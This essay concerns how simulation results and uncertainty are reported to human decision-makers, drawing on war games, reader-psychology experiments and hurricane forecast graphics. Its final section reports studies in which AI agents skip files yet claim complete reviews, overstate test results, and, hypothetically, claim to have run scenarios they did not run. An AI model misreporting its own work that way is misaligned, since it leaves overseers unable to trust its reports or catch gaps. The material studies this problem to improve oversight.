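Suppose a staff scores the two evacuation plans out of ten on two criteria. Plan A gets 8 and Plan B gets 1 for the chance that nobody is stranded. For how well they limit a disaster, Plan A gets 2 and Plan B gets 7. Plan A wins by 10 to 8, but if the commander counts the second criterion double, Plan B wins by 15 to 12. The commander can see and change these weights. But Plan A might get the same 2 whether the bridge closed early in 300 runs or in 3, because the second score measures how bad the disaster is, not how often it happens.

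No staff has time to play every plan against everything the enemy might do, so planners usually pick two enemy courses of action, the most likely and the most dangerous. For Plan A, this would be like reporting only the runs with 0 and 2,000 people stranded, without their weights.

The pair also leaves out everything in between. Suppose the enemy could attack in five ways, and a commander must choose between two defensive plans, X and Y.

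| Enemy attack | Probability | Losses under Plan X | Losses under Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 30% | 100 | 120 |
| Three others, combined | 65% | 400 | 150 |
| Most dangerous | 5% | 500 | 600 |

Plan X does better than Plan Y against both attacks in the briefing. But its average losses are 315, almost twice Plan Y's 164, because even the most likely attack has less than a 50% chance of happening.

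Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, used both scales in *Report Launch* (2025), a discussion of a possible Chinese blockade of Taiwan from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington. He ranked a quarantine as the least dangerous Chinese action, a blockade as more dangerous and a full military campaign, such as a landing on the island, as the most dangerous. He thought planners spend too much time on how likely each one is, because that depends on world events. This is a fair warning against false precision, but a commander who has to divide a budget between anti-ship missiles and convoy escorts must still judge which threat to prepare for more, even without a number for how likely each one is.

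Unlike a river, an enemy also reacts to the plan, so if a staff settles on the most likely enemy action before writing its plan, the plan may make a different action more likely. Something like this happened in what was then the most expensive war game the United States had run.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002 to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. The exercise combined computer simulation with live troops, involved more than 13,500 people and cost $250 million. It ran for three weeks in July and August 2002. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue, a future American force. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command running the exercise, said beforehand that the game was "free play" and that Red could win.

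Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

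The controllers then put most of the ships back in the game. Van Riper (2002) wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that they counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They based that number on what Blue needed to continue. A technical review had found a fault in the simulation that prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, but removing all the hits by air-launched missiles would have saved only one ship.

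Van Riper's report also describes how the controllers dealt with later obstacles.

| Obstacle for Blue | What the controllers did |
|---|---|
| Red's air defences threatened a scheduled landing | Told Red to switch on its radars and absorb Blue's strikes |
| Blue could not get favourable odds on four defended islands | Had Red's troops on two of the islands surrender |
| Blue could not find Red's commander | Supplied his location every day until his planned death on 9 August |

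They also barred Red from using chemical weapons. For part of the exercise, only Blue could start fights at night. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days, and Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

The public got two very different accounts of the exercise. The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, by U.S. Joint Forces Command, called it a "major milestone". Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports that the same 752-page document described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper wrote that the result was "preordained" from at least 31 July and that presenting the exercise as anything more than training wasn't credible. Van Riper's report was classified. Jones requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 after five agencies reviewed it, according to the National Security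 Archive (2024).

The two accounts differ less on the facts than those phrases suggest. Zenko quotes the official report, which says the controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", ensuring Blue's victory. The official report therefore contained the most important fact about the result, but the public had to wait eight to ten years for it. In the meantime, officials told reporters that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts.

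Kernan had a practical reason to restart. Paratroopers and Marines had left their normal training for the exercise, and they were available for the live landing only during a 36-hour window. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. Zenko later told Jones that the live exercises couldn't have gone ahead realistically with the fleet sunk in the Gulf. Van Riper's account also has a weakness, since a single surprise attack can't show how often such an attack would work. Kernan told him that a real enemy would never have done it.

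These are good reasons to restart the game, but they don't justify using Blue's later victory as evidence for the new concepts. The exercise was effectively two runs under different rules, and two sentences would have been enough to report it:

> Playing freely, Red sank 19 ships within ten minutes. The controllers restored most of them and restricted Red, and Blue then won.

Some of the claimed successes could mislead for the same reason. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, William Hobbins, who led the air and space component, said that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of Red's air defences. The controllers had told Red to leave its radars on, and a reader would want to know that even though Blue's aircraft may well have destroyed those defences in the simulation. Hobbins may have been describing other strikes, and only a record of the controllers' instructions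 alongside the results would show whether he was.

Van Riper could write his report because he had kept the controllers' messages. For a computer planner, the equivalent would be a run log that also shows every change people made to the results. If the log left out those changes, an overseer could find that a summary matched it and still not know that someone had altered the results, for example by refloating ships.

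Bell, who lost the fleet, called the attack "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". He later estimated he had set up at least 20 teams to challenge his own side's plans. The run that the controllers overruled was probably the most useful to the participants.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports on a CSIS war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Players made the decisions, and fixed rules based on history and weapons data determined the results. The team played the game 24 times and reported that "in most scenarios" the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and kept Taiwan autonomous.

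The team chose the assumptions for each of the 24 games rather than drawing them at random, so the results are not probabilities. It began with a base scenario, in which every assumption had its most likely value, and then changed some of them. The pessimistic games all assumed that a plentiful American missile, designed for targets on land, could not hit ships at sea. Most also assumed other problems, such as a late American response or poorly prepared Taiwanese troops. In a separate game, Taiwan fought alone. The last game, "Ragnarok", was designed to find out what it would take for China to win against American intervention.

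| Assumptions | Games | China defeated | Stalemate leaning against China | Stalemate, unclear | Stalemate leaning towards China | China wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 18 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ragnarok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers of games come from the report's appendix. The main text lists 19 pessimistic games and two optimistic ones, but its outcomes for the pessimistic games add up to only 15.

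The table has six clear Chinese defeats. Even if all three missing results were defeats, the total would be nine out of 24, which isn't most. "Most" is correct if the stalemates leaning against China also count, or if it means that Taiwan was still autonomous when play stopped, which was true in 22 games. But the typical game covered about three weeks of fighting, and Cancian and colleagues say a full campaign would generally take months.

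The share of victories also depends on how many games of each kind the team played. In the base and pessimistic games together, China was clearly defeated in 5 of 21, or 24 per cent. If the team had instead played 18 base games and 3 pessimistic ones, with the same rate of defeats in each group, the share would have been about 60 per cent.

Cancian and colleagues played so many pessimistic games because China did badly in the base scenario, and they wanted to see whether that result would hold under assumptions more favourable to China. A stress test should include many bad cases, but that makes a simple count of its results meaningless as a forecast.

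Using only the base scenario wouldn't solve the problem, because it can be more likely than any other single combination of assumptions and still be very unlikely to match the real war. The team's scorecard lists 25 alternative assumptions. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that none was true would be about 7 per cent.

The average within each group can also hide differences in how teams played. The United States lost an average of 270 aircraft in the base games and 484 in the pessimistic ones. Losses in the pessimistic games ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because of how the American players behaved. Aggressive teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and lost them on the ground, while cautious teams held back. The spread in the evacuation runs comes from luck, but the spread in these games comes partly from choices that an American commander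 could make.

Cancian and colleagues warn that their detailed figures are not precise predictions, but Task & Purpose, a military news site, called the expected American casualties "the prediction made by" CSIS. The report's summary also doesn't fully match its chapter on results. The summary's opening paragraph says that the United States and its allies lost "tens of thousands of servicemembers", while the chapter puts their losses at "thousands of personnel".

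The report states that China is unlikely to succeed if four conditions hold: Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days and at full strength, American forces can use their bases in Japan, and they have enough long-range air-launched anti-ship missiles. This is a better summary than "in most scenarios" because a reader can disagree with the team about how likely the conditions are and still use it. The approach is a version of scenario discovery that relies on human judgement and two dozen games instead of thousands of runs.

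Some of the evidence is weak because there were so few games. Japan was neutral in only one game, and in that game the missile also could not hit ships. Still, China does not choose any of the four conditions, so a briefing that varied only the enemy's actions, from most likely to most dangerous, would have missed them all.

For its next study, a 2025 report on a blockade of Taiwan, CSIS ran 26 games and arranged many of them in a grid. One axis shows how far China escalates, from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. The other shows how far Taiwan and the United States go in response. CSIS fixed both levels in advance for nineteen of the games, so a reader can look up the combination that seems most plausible.

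In one of these games, China attacked shipping offshore, and Taiwan and the United States escorted convoys through. Taiwan's electricity production fell as low as 35 per cent of its peacetime level but recovered by the end of the 20 weeks, with more than a hundred merchant ships lost. A reader given only the final level would think the blockade had failed and had little effect on the island, while a reader given only the lowest level might conclude that the convoys had failed.

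Five more games let the players choose how far to escalate. Some ended in a high level of violence, and in others the players found a way to de-escalate. These games show more about how escalation might develop than games with fixed levels of escalation can. But five games with particular players are far too few to estimate how often real governments would back down.

### AI planning tools in 2025 and 2026

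AI tools could end the shortage of games. The US Army's COA-GPT ("Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer") generates plans and helps staff compare them. Soldiers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army tried it in July 2026 at Project Convergence, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement describes how soldiers give the system instructions but not how the system reports uncertainty to them.

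The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints are short experiments in which companies' software and human crews work on the same battle management problems. After the second sprint, in summer 2025, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* claimed that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* also gives early results in which the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams.

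None of these figures is a count of simulated outcomes. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem, which is more than a commander can read, and many may be minor variations on each other. The Air Force also says that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If 30 per cent of 300 options were invalid, the commander would have 90 bad ones to avoid, so how the software ranked and described the options would matter more than how many it produced.

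Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that machines would generate courses of action in the next experiment and help "illuminate risk". *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that Canada and the United Kingdom took part in the 2025 series.

The most detailed public example of how such a tool reports uncertainty comes from a class at the Army's staff college, where 32 officers used a language model in November 2025 to judge the results of their moves in a war game. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by staff and students at the college, claims that they finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed no more than two. After each turn, the model wrote 800 to 1,200 words, with tables of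 losses. In one sample result, Blue loses an average of 25 per cent of its surface ships per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The model also had to label its confidence, for example as "High (75–100%)".

An average with a standard deviation is more than most briefings include, but it covers only one engagement. Suppose Blue loses an average of 25 per cent of its remaining ships in each of four engagements, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 32 per cent of the ships would survive all four. If the variation is only luck, good and bad results partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the final survival rate is about 4 percentage points. If the variation instead reflects doubt about how good the enemy's missiles are, the error is the same in every engagement, and survival could easily be as low as 24 per cent or as high as 41. A commander can't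 tell which kind of uncertainty is involved from the average and standard deviation alone.

The college's staff and students also write that the model used hundreds of Monte Carlo draws in each turn, which made nine turns equivalent to 900. This count is generous because the model gave the officers updated positions and fuel stocks after each turn, so the next turn apparently started from a single result. In that case, the draws show how each turn could vary but not how whole campaigns could. The article also doesn't explain whether a separate program made and stored the draws or the language model simply wrote down the figures.

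The officers corrected the model when its loss estimates were too optimistic, and they raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile attacks. These corrections probably made the game more realistic, unlike many of those in Millennium Challenge. Whether or not a correction makes the game more realistic, a commander who reads the final figures should be able to see which ones the officers changed.

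It is hard to say whether the tools in use do better. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security and commercial restrictions leave few public technical details or evaluations of complete systems. Some tools may well give users full outcome distributions, but the public evidence is mostly about speed and quantity, and much of it comes from the organisations that built or ran the tools.

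Joseph Chretien, a retired Army simulations officer who designs board games, has been more open about what went wrong. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes how he turned a game about military supply lines into a computer simulation, with AI helping to write the code. He ran 1,000 campaigns between two fictional armies to test whether the rules produced believable behaviour.

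The first version of the program measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains. Chretien also found "ghost trucks" and stalemates caused by the program rather than the situation it was meant to represent. Each time something looked implausible, he traced the cause, fixed it and ran the campaigns again. He concluded that he had learned more from these errors and absurd outcomes than from the final tables of how often each side won.

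Those tables could have looked very convincing, because if each side wins about half of 1,000 campaigns, the standard error of the win rate is only about 1.6 percentage points. But it would be just as small in a version of the simulation where trucks drive through mountains. A strange run isn't always a mistake, though, since some decisions that looked irrational made sense once Chretien understood the supply problems behind them. An overseer should therefore ask to see a few of the strangest runs as well as the worst ones, and have someone who knows the roads look at them before anyone relies on the averages.

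## What do readers infer from stories, probability words and pictures?

A writer who has decided to report the 300 runs in which Plan A strands 2,000 people could tell a story about a closed bridge, call the outcome "unlikely", or draw a shaded band on a chart. Experiments on readers suggest that these choices would give the overseer quite different ideas of the risk.

### Stories and the conjunction effect

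Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, but people often judge that they are when one seems to explain the other. *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a 1982 study in which 245 Canadian students estimated the probability of disasters in the coming year. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together, even though the first group's question included floods caused by earthquakes.

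People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is called the conjunction effect, and expertise doesn't remove it. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another gave a 0.47 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations.

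Suppose a summary of Plan A describes a tree trunk that drifts downstream after dark, jams against a pier and forces the police to close the bridge. Unless every early closure involved a tree trunk, the story matches fewer than 300 runs. An overseer may still find it more likely than the statement that the bridge closes early.

Stories can also make a plan look safer than it is. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a plan's success seem too likely, because success needs a chain of likely steps while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. If a plan has ten independent steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, an overseer who reads through them will find every one believable, but the plan will succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

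Detail may also make readers overconfident. The more fully a storyline describes one route to an outcome, the harder it is to think of others. Analysts have often built long-range energy projections around detailed storylines, and past projections have been systematically overconfident. But people also give ranges that are too narrow when they have no story to work from, so this record doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from the storylines.

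People make fewer mistakes about overlapping groups when they think in counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure can't be higher, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. When a new set of students was asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. The researchers designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how common the errors are in ordinary reading. The difference is still a reason to write "300 of 10,000 runs" next to any story about the bridge.

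### What readers remember a day later

Stories have an advantage that matters if the overseer reads the summary long before the flood. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024), people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. They first saw a statistic summarizing many reviews for one product, a single review told as a story for another, and no information for a third. A column by the same economists on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives the results for 984 people.

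| Information | Change in belief at once | Change in belief after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | About 20 percentage points | About 5 |
| Story | About 18 percentage points | About 12 |

Beliefs based on the story lasted longer than beliefs based on the statistic, even though the story contained only one review and the statistic contained many. But stories and statistics can be combined, and people remembered statistics better when the researchers added some context. Stories lost their advantage when people had read many similar ones, so six accounts of traffic jams would probably be no more memorable than a table.

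A vivid story may also keep influencing people after they learn that it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people analysts' recommendations about four imaginary companies. Two of the recommendations came with a short supporting story. For one company with a story and one without, people then learned that the information was about a different company, so it should not have affected their beliefs. The recommendation alone still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and the recommendation with a story moved them by 4.2. People were also more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation alone. About a third of the story's extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

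The effect was small, about 4 points, and it disappeared as a separate effect when the researchers made the wording neutral. It is therefore safer to write "The bridge closed with 2,000 people still waiting to cross" than to describe terrified families. The overseer will have less to unlearn if an engineer later finds that the simulator closes the bridge too often.

### Probability words

The IPCC's climate reports use probability words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that tested whether the public reads the words this way. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought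 the scientists meant.

In every sample, readers chose figures closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. Readers who saw the numerical range beside each word came closer to the intended meaning. For the most extreme words, the ranges doubled the share of answers that fitted the official definition.

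The numbers that define a probability word have to be in the same sentence as the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that in one of Budescu's earlier surveys, people opened a linked table of definitions only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the writers might have meant. They measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one. For example, if a reader answers 1–15 per cent and the official range is 5–20 per cent, the two share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

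The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with the official range in brackets after the word. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. Even 66 per cent is surprisingly low, since anyone in the brackets group could have scored 100 per cent by copying the range. Some readers apparently trusted their own sense of the word over the printed range.

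Official scales also define the same terms differently. A 3 per cent chance that the bridge closes early is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. On the scale used by American intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" starts at 5 per cent, so the same risk falls into the category below it, "almost no chance". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that some readers reverse the order of the terms.

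"Unlikely" has a further problem, which a better definition wouldn't solve. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 people in the UK saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise. They then completed a sentence with an amount that was "unlikely" or that had "a small possibility" of occurring.

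| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability readers gave the phrase | 24% | 19% |
| Chose an amount that no model projected | 60% | 11% |
| Explained a flood forecast with a reason against a flood | 97% | 20% |

Readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities but used them to talk about different things. The 86 per cent who passed a test on the graph chose amounts outside the models' range as often as everyone else, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the difference. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

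So a summary that calls the bridge closure unlikely could lead a fire chief to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A chief who takes "unlikely" to mean 20 per cent would calculate that Plan A strands more than 400 people on average, instead of 66. Another might take the word as a hint that the closure won't happen, or assume it refers to a freak event outside the simulation, and so not think about boats at all.

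Replacing "unlikely" with "likely not" doesn't help much. In another of the experiments, 802 people each read one of four statements about whether global warming would reach 3°C. Only 39 per cent of those told it was "likely" that warming would *not* reach 3°C said the statement drew their attention to the possibility that it might. The share was 34 per cent for "unlikely", 75 per cent for "a small probability" and 79 per cent for "a 10–33% probability". However, the four groups were about equally concerned about climate change, so directing attention to a risk may not be enough to make people worry about it.

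The University of Reading's *Engaging Decision Makers* describes a game in which 8,220 people decided where and when to sell ice cream. Players who saw the forecast as percentages scored higher than players who saw only weather symbols. This suggests that the public can use numbers, although writers sometimes prefer words because they think it can't.

A language model that writes the summary adds another translation between numbers and words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested whether such models convert probability words to numbers and back consistently. Most did, but a few did no better than chance. The run log already contains the number 300, so it is safest to have the model copy it.

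### Hurricane cones and simulated tracks

Hurricane forecasters have shown the public uncertain storm tracks for decades. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare tracks from many models, now including AI models, and settle on one official track. They issue a new one every six hours, with a written discussion of their reasoning. Until 2002 the public map showed this track as a line, and experts had to urge people not to focus on it. The center then added the "cone of uncertainty", a shaded area that widens with each day of the forecast.

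The National Hurricane Center explains that forecasters make the cone by drawing a circle around each point on the official track and shading the area the circles sweep out. Each circle is large enough to hold two-thirds of the forecasters' own errors over the previous five years, so its size doesn't depend on how much the models disagree about a storm. At any given forecast time, the storm's centre should be outside its circle in about a third of forecasts.

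Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, reports a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half wrongly thought the cone showed every path the storm might take. Better-educated people were more likely to misread some parts of it. The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre, not the area the storm could damage. In 2022 the official track for Hurricane Ian pointed near Tampa Bay, but less than 36 hours later the storm came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the right-hand edge of the cone. The sea flooded places well outside it. At least 161 people died, though Henson doesn't estimate how many had relied on the cone.

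Widening the cone would warn more people, but more of them would then see storms miss them year after year. The National Hurricane Center is testing a compromise in 2026. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* replaces the circles with ellipses that should contain the storm's centre 90 per cent of the time. Forecasters usually make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction, so the new cone is only slightly larger than the old one, and most of the increase is in its length.

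The center does build its coastal flooding forecast from simulations. Henson describes a model that calculates the flooding from as many as 1,000 simulated storms. For each stretch of coast, the public map then shows a water level that the sea should exceed only 10 per cent of the time. One forecaster calls this a "reasonable worst case".

This works when the outcomes rise smoothly, since a flood slightly beyond the 90 per cent level is only slightly deeper. Plan A's outcomes don't rise smoothly. A band covering the best 90 per cent of its runs would stretch from 0 to 40 people stranded, and so would one covering 95 per cent. Anyone who read the edge of the band as a limit, as many Floridians read the cone, would conclude that the plan could not leave 2,000 people stranded.

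Plotting individual tracks avoids the false edge but introduces another error. Lace Padilla and colleagues found in 2017 that people who see a set of possible hurricane tracks may give too much weight to a single line if it crosses the place they are asked about. In 2015, Jessica Hullman and colleagues tested an animated display that shows one possible outcome after another. Viewers compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately with the animation than with error bars, partly because they could count what they saw.

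Animation would suit Plan A only if the overseer watched for long enough. After 20 randomly chosen runs, there is a 54 per cent chance that the overseer has not seen the bridge close early. After 100 runs, which take 50 seconds at two per second, the chance is still about 5 per cent.

### Comparing many outputs

In the evacuation example, runs differ by a single number, but the full account of a run may be several paragraphs of text. Researchers who ask a language model the same question many times also have to compare many texts. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 such researchers for *Beyond One Output*. The interviewees looked for the typical output, the spread, the points where outputs diverged and the outliers, which they considered rare but especially important for safety. They had no agreed way to measure any of these in text, and mostly read through outputs until they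 had an impression.

Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges a model's outputs into one diagram. Wording that several outputs share appears once, and the paths split where the outputs differ. A reader could follow the beginning of one output into the end of another and read a text that the model never wrote, so the tool draws each real output as a continuous line. A summary that merged simulated runs would carry the same risk.

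The researchers compared the diagram with a plain list in three experiments. Participants acted as game designers and read descriptions of monsters and places.

| Task | More accurate format | Average difference | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | Diagram | 12 percentage points | 36 |
| Answer detailed questions about one set | List | 6 percentage points | 26 |
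| Find specific differences between two sets | List | 10 percentage points | 40 |

The groups were small, and the comparison for a single set leaves out 18 of the 44 people, some of whom ran out of time. Still, the pattern is plausible, and 80 per cent of participants viewed combining the two formats positively. In all three experiments, participants thought the diagram gave them a better understanding of the range of outputs, even though in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list. An overseer's preference for a chart is therefore weak evidence that the chart helps them understand the results.

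### A page for the evacuation plan

These experiments suggest that a mayor or fire chief choosing between the two plans should get a short list of counts with one story attached. Every count should be out of the same 10,000 runs, so that the reader can see which outcomes include others. The page should avoid "unlikely" and similar words, and it doesn't need a chart, because five outcomes fit in two sentences.

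The story should describe a real run in neutral language and include only details that are true of all 300 early closures. Otherwise, the overseer would take 300 to be the count of a rarer event. If the mayor will read the page in spring and use it in autumn, the story is worth more space. If the decision is due in ten minutes, the writer could drop the story and keep the sentence about the bridge.

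None of the experiments tested a whole page like this on people who had to approve a plan, so the combination is a reasonable guess. It would read:

> The planner simulated each plan 10,000 times. Plan A sends everyone over the bridge. It stranded nobody in 8,200 runs, 40 people in 1,500 runs and 2,000 people in 300 runs, for an average of 66. The bridge closed early in those 300 runs and in no other Plan A runs. In run 4,127, for example, it closed while 2,000 people were still waiting to cross, and the plan gave them no other way out. Plan B sends some of the traffic along the inland road. It stranded 50 people in 9,700 runs and 150 people in 300 runs, for an average of 53. The planner recommends Plan A because its goal is to have nobody stranded in as many runs as possible. Under that goal, a run with 40 people stranded and a run with 2,000 stranded count as equally bad.

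## How accurately do current AI systems report what they examined?

The page for the two evacuation plans starts with the claim that the planner simulated each plan 10,000 times. This claim describes the planner's own work, and all the later figures depend on it. The closest evidence on how far to trust such claims comes from coding agents. These are language models that work on a task by opening and editing files and running commands, then write a report for the person who assigned the task.

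### Claims of a complete review

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five review tasks with between 100 and 519 files each. One task was to audit the security of a billing service, and another was to check a collection of mathematical proofs. The agent then wrote a one-page brief and explained how it had scoped the review. Each task's files fit within the amount of text every model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The test, called OverclaimBench, covers 12 models and 1,140 reviews.

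To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed every line of text that appears in only one of a task's files. They counted a file as opened if any of its unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's commands. This rule is lenient because one line out of hundreds is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of the reviews.

A language model then compared each report with the list of opened files. In 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Some models mostly failed to mention the gap rather than claiming a complete review. Grok-4.6 left 82 reviews incomplete. It falsely claimed to have finished 8 of them and didn't mention the unopened files in another 54.

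Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response, and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find each one. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the necessary lines, and 1.8 per cent of the others.

| Coverage and report | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
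| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, but their readers knew to look further. The rates combine five tasks of different difficulty, so part of the difference may come from which tasks the agents left unfinished.

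In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the work to helper agents. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures don't give the error rate of AI reports in general. Newer models are also already available. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, much as rewarding approval would favour summaries that leave out the bridge, but they didn't test this. OpenAI had already tried to correct false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The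 three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports on 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

### A planner that says it tested every scenario

Suppose the operators ask the planner to test Plan A under 240 scenarios with different water levels, warning times and amounts of traffic. The planner tests 200 of them but reports in its summary that it tested all 240. An overseer who reads this has no reason to ask about the other 40, even if they include the highest floods. If the planner reported testing 200 of the 240, the overseer could ask which ones were missing.

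This claim is easy to check with a run log, by counting the scenarios that have at least one run. But counting a scenario as tested after one run is as lenient as counting a file as read after one line. A single run will probably miss a rare event such as an early bridge closure, so a summary that says "all 240 scenarios" should also give the smallest number of runs that any scenario received. The reviews had a similar weakness. Smyth and colleagues found that, of the reviews in which the agent had opened every file, 17.8 per cent covered less than half of the lines.

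An agent can also read something and describe it wrongly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, the reports that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and written the usual version. Similarly, a language model that has seen thousands of runs in which everyone crosses the bridge might describe run 4,127 the same way, even if not everyone crossed.

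### Errors in everyday reports

Agents also make false or unsupported claims in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record of what the agent had done up to then or went beyond what that record could support.

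Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program it had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

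Both agents had run a real check, and it had passed. A planner could make the same mistakes. It could simulate Plan A in a moderate flood and report that the plan works in a severe one, or it could change the order in which districts leave and then report the results from before the change. A run log would expose the second mistake only if it recorded which version of the plan each run used.

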